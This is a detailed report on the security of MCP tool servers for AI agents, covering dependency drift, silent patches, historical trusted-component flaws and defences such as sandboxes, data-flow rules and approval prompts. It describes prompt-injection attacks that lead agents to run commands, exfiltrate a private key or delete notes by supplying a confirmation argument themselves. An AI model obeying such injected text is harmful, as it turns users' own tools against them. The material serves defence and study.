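Even with a well-maintained server, it can be hard to know which code is running. Security teams often pin a server, or configure it to run one exact version, but its dependencies (the other packages it needs) can still change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that one server, which the network-security company Corelight pinned on an administrator's workstation, ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version,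 including the cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

Nobody had edited the configuration. The changes came from uvx, a launcher that downloads a Python package and starts it from a single line of configuration. Developers usually declare dependencies loosely, and uvx chooses versions that fit when it builds the server's environment. Here is an invented example:

```
configured server:     calendar-server 1.4.0
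declared dependency:   date-tools 2.0 or later
built on Monday:       date-tools 2.3
built on Thursday:     date-tools 2.4
```

The server is version 1.4.0 on both days, but some of its code differs. A lock file can prevent this by listing the exact version of every dependency and a fingerprint of each one's contents. One community server that Corelight used had a lock file, but uvx ignored it and used the looser dependency declaration. Although uvx reused an existing environment for most launches, Corelight still found 19 builds of one release in its cache, about one every two days.

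Many of the changes may have been harmless, and some may have repaired flaws. But an attacker could take over one of the dependencies and publish a harmful version. That version may be online for only minutes or hours, so a machine that rebuilds its servers often is more likely to fetch it. On Corelight's workstation, a harmful version would have gained valuable access, because the servers there connected more than 1,600 times a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall. In June 2026, a worm attacked MCP-themed Python packages and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

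Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or image build. The sample is small and wasn't random, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to one server.

### Cached and frozen copies that miss a fix

Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from a lock file, starting it directly and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks it started them 457 times, and their lists of packages never changed. But frozen code gets old. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. A company that freezes its servers and then forgets them avoids unexpected updates but may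 keep running vulnerable code. James Lagermann, who did the work, checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night.

A server can also go out of date without anyone pinning it to a version. If the configuration names no version, uvx fetches the newest one on the first run. According to its documentation, uvx then reuses the cached copy until someone clears or refreshes the cache or requests another version. A user who first ran Anthropic's Git server this way before the December 2025 fixes could therefore still have had the flaws in January, even after restarting the server every day.

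Giuseppe Trovato warned about this in January 2026 in *How to Actually Patch CVE-2025-68145*. He also found that the official Docker image of the Git server still contained a version from about June 2025, so Docker users had no repaired image to download. The problem is harder to notice because the server has no command that displays its version. Trovato also recommends uvx partly because it "always pulls latest patched version", which contradicts his own warning about the cache.

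Although uvx often rebuilt Corelight's servers, it can keep an old Git server for months. Help Net Security doesn't explain what triggered the rebuilds. In both cases, the code that runs depends on what is in the cache as well as on the configuration, and few users look at the cache.

| How the server starts | When a fix to the server arrives | Can dependencies change without a decision by the user? |
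|---|---|---|
| uvx, no version named | When someone refreshes the cache | Yes, when uvx rebuilds the environment |
| uvx, exact version | When the user changes the version | Yes, when uvx rebuilds the environment |
| uvx with `@latest` | At the next start after the release | Yes |
| Docker image | When the publisher builds a new image and the user downloads it | Only with a new image |
| Frozen installation | When the user reinstalls it | No |

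The official advice has not been consistent. The Model Context Protocol website advises users to always name an exact version, change it when a security fix appears, and remember that naming a version doesn't cover dependencies. But the configuration in the Git server's instructions named no version, as rulestack pointed out in November 2026. Someone who followed those instructions could easily have missed the October fix for the nested `.git` file.

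The newest version isn't always the safest. rulestack also mentions an advisory about a regression in the Filesystem server, meaning an update broke something that used to work. A user with an older, pinned version may avoid such a flaw.

A cut-off date is a reasonable compromise. Willison's *Using uvx in GitHub Actions in a cache-friendly way* describes a setting that makes uvx choose the newest packages available on a given date. He uses it for automated builds, but it should work for tool servers too. With a date about a week in the past, uvx would avoid a hijacked version published yesterday. However, the user has to keep moving the date forward, and urgent fixes would arrive late.

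### A repaired flaw that scanners miss

Users also need to know that a flaw exists. Many companies rely on vulnerability scanners, which compare installed software versions with published records of flawed versions. If nobody has published a record of a flaw, the scanner gives no warning.

*Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Pillar Security privately told the developers of the coding agent OpenCode about a critical remote code execution flaw at the end of August 2026. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed the flaw on 28 September in version 1.18.33 but issued no CVE number or security advisory, so scanners that rely on those records would not have flagged version 1.18.32 as vulnerable. In the three weeks before Pillar published its account on 19 October, an attacker could have worked out the flaw by comparing the two versions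 of the open-source code, while users had no particular reason to update quickly.

The flaw was in the client, and exploiting it required a malicious tool server, so it differs from a mistake in a non-malicious server. When OpenCode connected to a remote server that required a login, the server could supply a web address containing a hidden command. On Windows, a library OpenCode used passed the address to PowerShell, a command interpreter, without escaping it properly. Anomaly told Pillar that malicious servers were outside its threat model. That may be why Anomaly issued no advisory, but it had changed the code, and people running the old version needed to know.

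Anomaly added a check on the type of address, but Pillar says the crucial change was an update to the library, because a harmful address can also begin with `https`. Frozen dependencies are risky because a server that uses an old library keeps that library's flaws, even if the server's own code is sound.

A flaw can get a CVE number even when the developers say little about it. Security.NL's *Lek in OpenCode laat websites willekeurige code op systeem gebruikers uitvoeren* describes an earlier OpenCode flaw that let any website run code on a user's machine. The researcher Vladimir Panteleev said the developers had patched this one silently too, and OpenCode didn't appear to mention the CVE number anywhere. A scanner can still look for the flaw because it has a number, CVE-2026-22812.

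The flaws Glow Labs found in the archived reference servers have no CVE numbers. npx also starts those servers without adding them to a project's list of dependencies, where many scanners look. Glow Labs therefore advises security teams to search their agents' configuration files for the old package names and to switch to the service owner's server if there is one.

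## Trusted components in conventional software

Outdated packages, unannounced fixes and mistakes like the one in the folder server caused trouble long before AI agents existed. For decades, attackers who lacked permission to do something have used programs from honest publishers to do it. These older cases show which remedies worked and help us judge how much a language model changes.

### Why a trusted base should be small

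In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's plan for doing this safely. The plan relied on a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. Users must be unable to tamper with this mechanism, programs must be unable to bypass it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

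Existing systems were far too large for that. Anderson's example was GCOS III, an operating system for a large Honeywell computer. With its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with this protection switched off. The operating system acted for the user with far more power than the user had, so a mistake almost anywhere in it could be dangerous.

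Anderson also put little faith in teams hired to break into a system, because a team that succeeded might not have found every flaw, and a team that failed hadn't shown that the system was secure. Similarly, a tool server that passes a scan may still have flaws.

Engineers now use the term "trusted computing base", which NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines as all the hardware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce a system's security policy. The US Department of Defense built its criteria for secure computers around the idea, and the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books* dates the first edition of those criteria to August 1983. Badly written code might endanger the protection only if it is inside the base.

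A tool server that runs on a laptop without a sandbox effectively joins the trusted base for the user's files, along with its dependencies. The server that Corelight pinned had 69 packages, and a serious flaw in one of them could be enough to compromise those files. A connector with little code of its own can therefore still add a lot to the trusted base.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder turned this kind of reasoning into eight design principles, which Levchenko was still teaching four decades later in *Principles* (2017). They wanted protection code kept simple because a mistake that opens an unwanted path doesn't show up in normal use, since normal users don't try such paths. The folder server's flaw is a mistake of this kind. Finding such mistakes, they argued, requires reading the code line by line, which is practical only if there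 isn't much of it.

Another principle is to list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. If a developer forgets an entry on an allowed list, a legitimate request fails and somebody complains, whereas a forgotten entry on a forbidden list lets an attack succeed, and probably nobody notices. Langflow's filters failed because they relied on forbidden lists.

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted each program to have only the rights it needs, partly to limit the damage from mistakes and partly to reduce the number of programs to audit. They were sceptical of systems that check permission once and remember the answer. A user who gives an agent's tool standing approval is relying on such a remembered answer.

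### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy calls his account of it "nearly true", with only inessential details changed. The incident involved a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run.

1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it the right to write to files in SYSX.
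2. Anyone who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output.
3. A user learned the name of the company's billing file, which was in SYSX too, and gave that name.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers several repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. A ban on SYSX would have blocked users with legitimate access to it, and a ban on the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy doesn't blame the code that wrote the debugging output, which was correct until the staff gave the compiler an extra right. JPMorgan's documentation server became unsafe in much the same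 way.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and no way to indicate which one applied to a particular file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them, but some applications soon needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and gives the holder the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. Someone with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the compiler would never need to check whether a name was acceptable.

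Anthropic's Git server opened whichever repository the model named, a path flaw very close to the one in Hardy's story. If the server had held a capability granting access only to the chosen repository, no path the model named could have led outside it, and the maintainers would not have had to keep repairing the boundary. The `git_diff` flaw would have remained, but Git could have overwritten only files inside the repository.

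In an agent, either the model or the server could be the deputy. The server receives only a string, with no record of whether it came from the user's request or a stranger's web page.

Hardy's compiler did harm even though nobody had tampered with it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) describes a compiler he deliberately altered to add a secret password to the Unix login program. The compiler also added the same alteration to new copies of itself, so the source code showed no trace. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they didn't write entirely themselves. His warning addresses malice but not mistakes, since an organisation that writes every line of its internal connector can still introduce an injection flaw.

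### Unix programs that run with their owner's rights

On Unix and Linux, a program normally has the rights of the person who starts it. An administrator can mark a program "setuid", which gives it the rights of its owner instead. The owner is often root, the account with full control of the system. The `passwd` command needs root's rights because users must be able to change their own passwords but not edit the file that holds everyone's passwords. People accept such programs because they come with the operating system or because an administrator installed them.

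The hostile input comes from a local user, who controls the program's arguments and environment variables. Suppose a setuid program starts `ls` by name, without giving its full path. The system searches the folders listed in the PATH variable, and the user can put their own folder first. If that folder contains a different program called `ls`, the setuid program may run it as root. This attack requires no flaw in the real `ls` and no unusual characters in the user's input.

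Linux developers later made the system discard several dangerous variables before a setuid program starts, but a flaw in `pkexec`, a setuid program that most major Linux distributions installed by default, let attackers undo that protection. The security company Qualys disclosed the flaw in January 2022. If a user started `pkexec` with an empty argument list, it treated an environment variable as an argument. An attacker could use this to restore a variable that the system had just removed, and so become root. The flaw had been in the program since its first version in 2009.

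Better coding and removing unneeded privileges both reduced the problem. The `ping` command, which tests whether another machine responds, often used to run as root just to send its packets. Many Linux systems now give it a much narrower permission. A mistake in `ping` still matters on those systems, but no longer puts the whole machine at risk. Some setuid programs remain because users still need them for tasks such as changing their passwords.

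### ActiveX controls marked safe for scripting

ActiveX controls were Microsoft's components for Windows programs and web pages. A script on a web page could call a control on the visitor's machine, and the control ran with the visitor's rights and without a sandbox. Publishers could sign their controls. CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000) explains that a signature showed who had produced a control and that nobody had changed it since, but did not guarantee that the producer was well-intentioned or competent.

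The experts thought very few deliberately malicious controls existed. They were much more worried about attackers exploiting flaws in legitimate controls to "repurpose" them, and warned that "unsafe controls can come from trusted sources". Their warning would apply almost word for word to official tool servers.

Microsoft knew that software from a trusted publisher could still be unsafe for scripts to call. *Scripting Security Hazards*, a guidance page for ActiveX developers, gives the example of Microsoft Word. A user can reasonably trust Word, but a hostile script that controls Word can delete the user's files. Developers therefore had to declare whether each control was "safe for scripting", meaning that no script, however malicious, could use it to do harm.

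Microsoft got this wrong for one of its own controls. Office 2000 had a help feature called "Show Me", which operated the program's menus for the user. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Office 2000 UA Control incorrectly marked safe for scripting* (2000), Microsoft had correctly signed the control behind it and incorrectly marked it as safe. An attack could work like this:

1. The user views a web page or an email that contains the attacker's script.
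2. The script uses the control to open Office's macro security settings and choose the least secure option. Macros are small programs inside documents.
3. The script links to a second document, whose macros now run without a warning and can do almost anything the user can.

With the default settings of the time, the user didn't have to open an attachment or approve anything. Microsoft's patch removed the dangerous functions, and this also disabled "Show Me". The new version kept its "safe for scripting" mark, which was presumably more justified after the change.

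Microsoft could also disable a bad control with the "kill bit", a setting on the user's machine that stops Internet Explorer from loading that control. Microsoft (2008) lists it as the browser's first check. The same article discusses two Microsoft controls that had worried people on security mailing lists. Attackers couldn't exploit them through Internet Explorer because the browser didn't treat them as safe, and a flaw in a trusted component is much less urgent if attackers can't reach it.

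Later versions restricted more controls in advance. Microsoft's *ActiveX Security* describes ActiveX Opt-In, which disabled controls that other software had installed unless they were on an approved list. Microsoft's *A break from the past, part 2* (2015) announced that Edge, its new browser, would not support ActiveX. TechRepublic later reported that Office 2024 would turn ActiveX off by default at launch and that Microsoft 365 would follow in April 2025, nearly 25 years after the workshop.

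One reason for the delay was that people used these features. A Microsoft article on script security argued that users who had to choose between an unusable web and an insecure one would always turn scripting back on.

### Antivirus engines that read hostile files

An antivirus program needs extensive rights to inspect the whole machine. It also has to open files that may be malicious, so an attacker only has to supply a file to exploit a flaw in it. Organisations install it because it comes from a security vendor and is meant to protect them.

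Ormandy (2016), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, found several critical flaws in the engine that Symantec used in all its Symantec and Norton antivirus products. One was in code for unpacking compressed programs. Each such file states its own sizes in several places. Symantec's code used one of these values to decide how much memory to set aside and another to decide how much data to copy into it:

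```
memory reserved:   size A, read from the file
data copied:       size B, read from the file
```

In an ordinary file, the data fits in the reserved space. An attacker could make size B larger than size A, so that the copy ran past that space and overwrote the memory after it. On Windows, Symantec ran this code in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The engine inspected files as they arrived, so an attacker could trigger the flaw by sending an email, even if the victim never opened it.

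A second flaw, in the code for reading PowerPoint files, at first seemed less serious because it affected the scanner only in its "aggressive" mode. Ormandy then found that an attacker could switch the scanner to that mode by putting certain content in a file.

Symantec had also built its engine partly from open-source libraries and hadn't updated them for at least seven years. Dozens of publicly known flaws in those libraries affected its products. Project Zero had found similar flaws in products from Comodo, ESET, Kaspersky and FireEye.

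Symantec fixed the flaws quickly, but code that reads dozens of complicated formats will probably contain others. Ormandy recommended a sandbox. In October 2018, Microsoft made one available for its own antivirus program, which it calls the first full antivirus product with this option. *Windows Defender's Sandbox* (Stevens, 2018) explains that parts of the program can now run in a process with few rights, which contains an attacker who exploits a flaw there. The sandbox doesn't fix flaws in the code, and according to Microsoft's instructions, an administrator has to enable it.

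### Signed drivers that attackers bring with them

A driver is a program that lets the operating system control hardware. Because drivers run in the Windows kernel, 64-bit versions of Windows normally refuse to load one without a valid signature. An attacker with administrator rights can get around this by installing a genuine, signed driver that has a known flaw. The attacker then sends the driver harmful requests and gains control of the kernel, often to shut down security software that an administrator can't easily stop.

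In 2020, the security company Sophos described ransomware called RobbinHood that did this with a driver from the hardware maker Gigabyte. Gigabyte had stopped using the driver, but its signature was still valid. The victims didn't need to own any Gigabyte hardware.

The ActiveX workshop had warned of this trick twenty years earlier. It said that after someone finds a flaw in a signed control, attackers can still offer the old version to anyone who trusts the signer. The publisher cannot prevent this by fixing the flaw. For drivers, Microsoft's main response is a list of known vulnerable drivers that Windows refuses to load. Microsoft turned the list on by default in the 2022 update to Windows 11, but it can cover only drivers that someone has reported.

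### What tool servers share with the older cases

The publishers in all four cases were honest, and the reasons for trusting them were mostly sound.

| Component | Why people accepted it | Source of the hostile input | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setuid program | It came with the system | A local user | Its owner's, often root |
| ActiveX control | Its publisher had signed it | A script in a web page or email | The user's |
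| Antivirus engine | A security vendor made it | Any file that reached the machine | Often the highest on the machine |
| Signed driver | It had a valid signature | An attacker with administrator rights | The kernel's |
| Tool server | A known vendor or colleague built it | Text that a model read, or a direct request | The user's or the operator's |

In each row, the component received its rights largely because of where it came from, but the damage depended on how it handled input from someone else. A valid signature on a driver or tool server proves only the component's origin.

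The read-only label on tools resembles the ActiveX "safe for scripting" mark. Developers apply both to their own software, which they may have misjudged. The ActiveX mark was a stronger claim because it covered malicious callers, while a read-only label describes only what the tool is for.

A bad tool server seems harder to withdraw than a bad ActiveX control was. Microsoft could distribute a kill bit to Windows machines, which stopped Internet Explorer from loading the control. The archived Puppeteer server has a deprecation notice on npm, but npx still starts it.

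The driver trick may also work against coding agents. An attacker who steers an agent could ask it to install a genuine official server with a known flaw, then exploit the flaw. This is conjecture, but both parts have happened separately. OX got Windsurf's agent to add a server to its configuration, and Glow Labs found agents installing archived servers with no attacker involved.

In the older cases, publishers fixed individual flaws, but much of the lasting improvement came from removing components' rights or refusing to load them. That is a reason to doubt that better code review alone will solve the problem for tool servers. However, Microsoft took decades to turn off ActiveX, and companies that depend on their connectors may be just as slow to restrict them.

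### What the model changes

ActiveX is the closest of the four to an agent, because an attacker's text could trigger calls to trusted components on the user's machine. But the attacker wrote those calls directly, as a script, and Internet Explorer could identify the page the script came from. It could therefore sort websites into zones and apply stricter rules to some of them. In an agent, the attacker's text and the user's request both go into the model, and the model writes the call. The application can inspect the call's tool and argument, but it can't reliably determine whether the call reflects the user's wishes or the attacker's.

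Plain language is also harder to check than a file or a script. Symantec could fix its unpacker by comparing two numbers before copying. No comparable test would have caught the calendar entry in LayerX's attack, because it contained a request to download and run some code, and a colleague might write a similar request for a good reason.

The Office attack needed both the help control and the macro system, just as Cyata's route to code execution needed two tools. But Microsoft made both components and could have tested them together. By contrast, users can connect an agent to any servers they like, and the model chooses which tools to use, and in what order, during the task. The 21,643 servers that Kraishan found in the official registry make about 234 million possible pairs, so nobody will test them all.

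The model also makes attacks less predictable. Ormandy described his PowerPoint exploit as completely reliable, but Sun and colleagues' attack on `context-sync` took eight rounds to work because the agent kept correcting the harmful path. This unpredictability can hinder both attackers and defenders. An attack that fails in a test may work the next day, and the model may make a different tool call when an investigator replays an incident. The server itself usually remains predictable, so its developer can test it with hostile arguments in the ordinary way, without a model.

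### An old flaw or a new kind of problem

Some of the evidence suggests that tool servers have an old kind of flaw, but the input that triggers it comes from a new source. A programmer from 2000 would have understood the repairs to Anthropic's Chrome extension and to `git_diff`. Attackers could exploit Letta and the MCP Inspector without using a model. Most of the flaws in Shi and colleagues' collection were taint-style vulnerabilities, which ordinary web applications have had for decades.

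That collection is weaker evidence about agents as a whole because it includes only reportable software flaws. LayerX's calendar attack would be hard to include because neither tool had a flaw to repair. That attack is the best evidence for the other view, that the model makes this a different kind of problem.

Hardy's story weakens that argument a little, because his compiler also did what its author intended. Even in the 1970s, a system could do harm without any obviously faulty line of code. But Hardy's remedy, capabilities, addressed the cause. The compiler would have used the user's authority for the user's file and Tymshare's for the statistics, so it could not have mixed the two.

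Capabilities would help less with an agent than with conventional software. They could confine the Git server to one repository and keep the Chrome extension away from the shell. But a user who installs Desktop Commander wants the agent to run commands, so the agent must hold a capability for running them. When the model reads the attacker's calendar entry, it can use that same capability for the attacker's purpose. The designers could withhold the capability whenever the agent has read outside text, which would make the agent less useful, or they could ask the user to approve each command.

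Cyata's combined attack on the Git server falls between the two views. Removing `git_init`, a conventional repair, blocked it. But the later steps used Git and a file-writing tool as their developers intended, so a repair of this kind may not stop the next combined attack.

For servers that are flawed but not malicious, the first view is mostly right. The defect is familiar and the known repair works whatever the model does, so a publisher can't reasonably blame an injection flaw on the novelty of AI. The second view is right about the agent around the server, where text from a stranger can trigger a call to a tool that has no defect. Repairing every injection flaw in a company's connectors would have stopped Koi's attack but would still leave the company exposed to LayerX's.

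## Which safeguards limit the damage

Fixing a tool server's code removes an injection flaw, but only after someone has found it. Pinned versions and warnings in tool descriptions reduce some of the remaining risk, but neither limits what an attacker's command can do once it runs. Limiting that damage requires safeguards outside the code, placed around the server, between tools, and at the point where a user approves a call.

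### In the server's code

Suppose the folder server should list only folders inside `/home/ana/shared`, on the laptop of a user called Ana. Here are the original call and a repaired one, in Python:

```
# Unsafe
subprocess.run(f'ls "{folder}"', shell=True)

# Repaired
base = Path("/home/ana/shared").resolve()
path = (base / folder).resolve()
if not path.is_relative_to(base):
    raise ValueError("Folder not allowed")
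subprocess.run(["ls", "--", str(path)])
```

The repaired version adds the model's value to the path of the shared folder. `resolve()` then finds the result's real location, following any links and any `..` ("one folder up"). The server rejects any location outside the shared folder. The last line runs `ls` without a shell and passes its arguments as a list, in which `--` marks the end of the options.

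| Change | Value it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments as a list | `photos"; echo "hello` | Values that `ls` reads as options |
| `--` before the value | `-R` | Paths that lead elsewhere |
| Check on the resolved path | `../.ssh`, or a link to it | Everything inside the shared folder |

The check has to come after `resolve()`, because the path `/home/ana/shared/../.ssh` starts in the right place and could pass an earlier check. Comparing paths as plain text is also risky, because `/home/ana/shared-old` begins with `/home/ana/shared`. `is_relative_to` avoids this by comparing whole folder names. Even the repaired code has a short gap between the check and the call to `ls`, during which an attacker who can already write to the shared folder could replace a folder with a link.

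Developers have to adapt these repairs to the program they call. In Git, `--` separates versions from file names, so the maintainers of Anthropic's Git server instead rejected values that begin with a dash. The developer of Anthropic's Chrome extension could have avoided escaping altogether by passing the address to AppleScript separately from the script.

A narrow tool leaves less to check. If Ana needs only two folders, the server could accept `photos` and `invoices` and refuse every other value. Prompt injection could then make the model list the wrong folder, but not much else. But somebody has to change the server when Ana wants a third folder.

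These repairs reliably block the values they target, so the main uncertainty is whether developers apply them everywhere. In Shi and colleagues' data, about one in ten repairs left the flaw exploitable. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes an automatic test that could catch some of these failures. The test infers from a tool's description and settings which files the tool should access, then tries a malicious request and a harmless one on a server with planted credentials.

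### Around the server

Now suppose the developer never made the repair, and a web page leads the model to pass this folder name:

```
photos"; cat "/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519
```

The unsafe server gives the shell this line:

```
ls "photos"; cat "/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519"
```

`cat` prints a file, in this case the private key that Ana uses to log in to other machines. If the server runs with Ana's full rights, it returns the key to the model along with the list of photos.

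Ana could instead run the same flawed server in a container, which gives a program its own restricted view of the machine's files and network:

```
docker run -i --rm --read-only --network none \
  --user 1000 --cap-drop ALL -w /data \
  -v /home/ana/shared:/data:ro folder-server
```

This command turns off the container's network access and runs the server without administrator privileges. It gives the server read-only access to Ana's shared folder and no access to her other files. The injection still succeeds, and the shell still runs `cat`, but `cat` reports that the key file doesn't exist.

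The attacker can still reach:

- every file in the shared folder, including any password that someone saved there;
- the model, because the output of the injected command returns as a tool result, which can contain new instructions;
- any credential the server needs for its work, such as a Jira connector's login token;
- the laptop's processor and memory, unless Ana also sets limits on them;
- the core of the operating system, which containers on Linux share with the host, so a flaw there could let the attacker out.

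`--network none` doesn't stop an attacker from getting data out through the model, because a server launched over stdio exchanges text with the application without using the network. If the agent also has an email tool, the attacker could make the server return a shared file and get the model to email it.

Small changes to the settings can undo much of this protection. *MCP-38* warns that an attacker can write a script to a host folder that the container can change, and get the host to run it. It also warns against giving a container access to the Docker socket, the channel that controls Docker. An attacker could use the socket to start a second container with access to the host's whole disk.

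*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends a similar setup for every server, with write access only to named folders, network access only to listed destinations and no credentials inherited from the host. *AgentBound*, which runs each server in a container with its own permissions, caused little delay. It added 150 to 300 milliseconds to start-up on a Mac, up to 400 on Debian Linux, and less than a millisecond per operation after that. It could not block attacks that stayed within a server's permissions.

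Configuring a sandbox is a bigger burden than the delay it adds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs its own settings and any access to the network or the host weakens the isolation. A container would have stopped Anthropic's Chrome extension from working, since the extension has to control a program on the host. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) uses a stricter sandbox to test servers before anyone adopts them. The sandbox gives a server one data folder, selected settings and no network access by default, but it can only run programs built for it, so other servers still need something like Docker.

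For a connector to an online service or a database, the rights attached to its account matter more than the files it can see. If the archived Postgres server had used a read-only database account, its flaw would not have let an attacker change any data. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, gives an example of overly broad access. Users of the GitHub server granted it access to all their repositories, so a compromised tool could copy private content into a public one.

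The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends that a client start with few permissions and request more when a task needs them. However, if the server doesn't specify which permissions a task needs, the client falls back to requesting every permission the server lists, and the server ends up with a broad token.

Short-lived tokens limit the damage after a theft, because a stolen token soon stops working. They help less while the attacker can still run commands on the server and steal the next token it receives. In May 2026 the NSA noted that MCP did not require tokens to expire.

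The NSA also recommends a filtering proxy, which allows outgoing connections only to listed destinations. Such a list would have stopped Google's medical-records tool from sending its token to an attacker's machine, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from sending data to a permitted site where anyone can post. The protocol's guidance recommends proxies too, and warns against hand-written address filters because attackers can write the same address in many formats. But its advice on SSRF covers the addresses that programs fetch during login, not tools that fetch pages, where Mohiuddin found the flaw.

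The NSA's recommendations on accounts and proxies are plausible, but the agency gives no test results for them.

### Between tools

Keeping the Git server and file-writing tools in separate agents would have blocked Cyata's route to code execution, and separating the calendar from Desktop Commander would have blocked LayerX's attack. The NSA similarly recommends keeping tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data. Separating tools makes agents less useful, because many people connect several tools so that one agent can use them together. A user who copies a calendar entry from one agent to the other may also copy the attacker's instructions.

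A less drastic method keeps the tools together but restricts what the agent may do with data from each source. Here is an invented set of rules:

```
after reading a calendar event:
  create a reminder    allow
  send an email        ask the user
  run a command        refuse
```

The last rule would have stopped LayerX's attack, however persuasive the event was. But the rules can't detect whether the event influenced a later command, so they also block commands the user wanted.

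*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested two policies for protecting sensitive data, one that limits what an agent may do after reading a sensitive source and another called ChainCaps. Both prevented forbidden copies, but they also refused to send an unrelated note after a sensitive read or make a legitimate copy to a private destination. The first policy added at most 0.16 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.3 milliseconds, and ChainCaps added seven to eight milliseconds. Users wouldn't notice either delay, but they would notice the refusals and might turn the policies off.

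A person could make the final decision instead, if the application shows the combined effect of a series of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a display that shows what the next action would cause, given the earlier ones. Reviewers who used it decided faster and made fewer unsafe approvals than reviewers who saw the same evidence as a plain log, but the sample was too small to be confident about the difference in approvals. The system behind the display sharply reduced unsafe effects when it could block actions itself.

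### At the user

Many applications run tools without asking the user for approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the code of 41 open-source applications and development kits that can call MCP tools. By default, 32 of them, including all 16 development kits, ran ordinary tool calls without any approval step. A server can also ask the user for confirmation through the application, but an estimated 90% of destructive tools, such as those that delete files or send messages, had no server-side confirmation.

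Server and application developers sometimes rely on each other to ask for confirmation. One server for mapping software skips its own confirmation because its developers expect the application to ask. Other servers require the argument `confirm=true`, which the model can supply itself. When Yao and colleagues injected instructions that called for deleting a note but didn't mention that argument, models still set it and succeeded in 127 of 169 deletion attempts.

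Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 25 applications and estimated that 60.7% of these pairs would run without approval. If every application required approval for any tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4%. But users would be interrupted much more often, with prompts for 82.6% of the pairs involving non-destructive tools instead of 32.5%. The flawed folder server would still run without a prompt because it is labeled read-only.

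Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are probably safe. In a more worrying experiment from the same article, a research company hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

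The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces the prompts. But developers describe similar habits in their own work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either, since the figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among the rest.

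*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

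An application can also hide the argument itself. Willison reproduced an approval window from April 2025 in which the data to be stolen was out of view to the right. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in Claude Desktop and Cline. The protocol's guidance requires applications with one-click installation to show the full command that starts a server, but it has no such rule for the arguments of tool calls.

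Anthropic now replaces most approval prompts in Claude Code with a second model that reviews each risky call. This reviewer became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced plans to extend it to most Claude apps. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Anthropic's figures imply that adding the human testers' refusals would have caught only six more of the 1,053.

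The reviewer sees the user's messages and the tool calls but not the tool results, so text on an attacker's web page can't reach it directly. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls. It may also miss attacks that exploit flaws in tool servers, because it judges each call without knowing how the server will handle it. The folder name containing `cat` looks suspicious, but an attack on the Git server's path flaw could name an ordinary project. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves.

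### What the July 2026 revision requires

The specification and its security guidance require some of these safeguards and only recommend others. The table compares each safeguard's status with what researchers have measured.

| Safeguard | Status in MCP | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a tool's inputs | Required of servers, method left open | Counts of failed repairs |
| Sandbox with limited files and network | Recommended | Delay measured |
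| Narrow permissions for logins | Recommended | Advice only |
| Rules on data flow between tools | Left to developers | Blocked copies and wrong refusals measured |
| Separating dangerous pairs of servers | Left to developers | Advice only |
| Approval prompts | Recommended | Missed dangers measured |

The guidance also forbids clients from using a shell to open web addresses. Following this rule would have prevented OpenCode's flaw, in which an address reached PowerShell.

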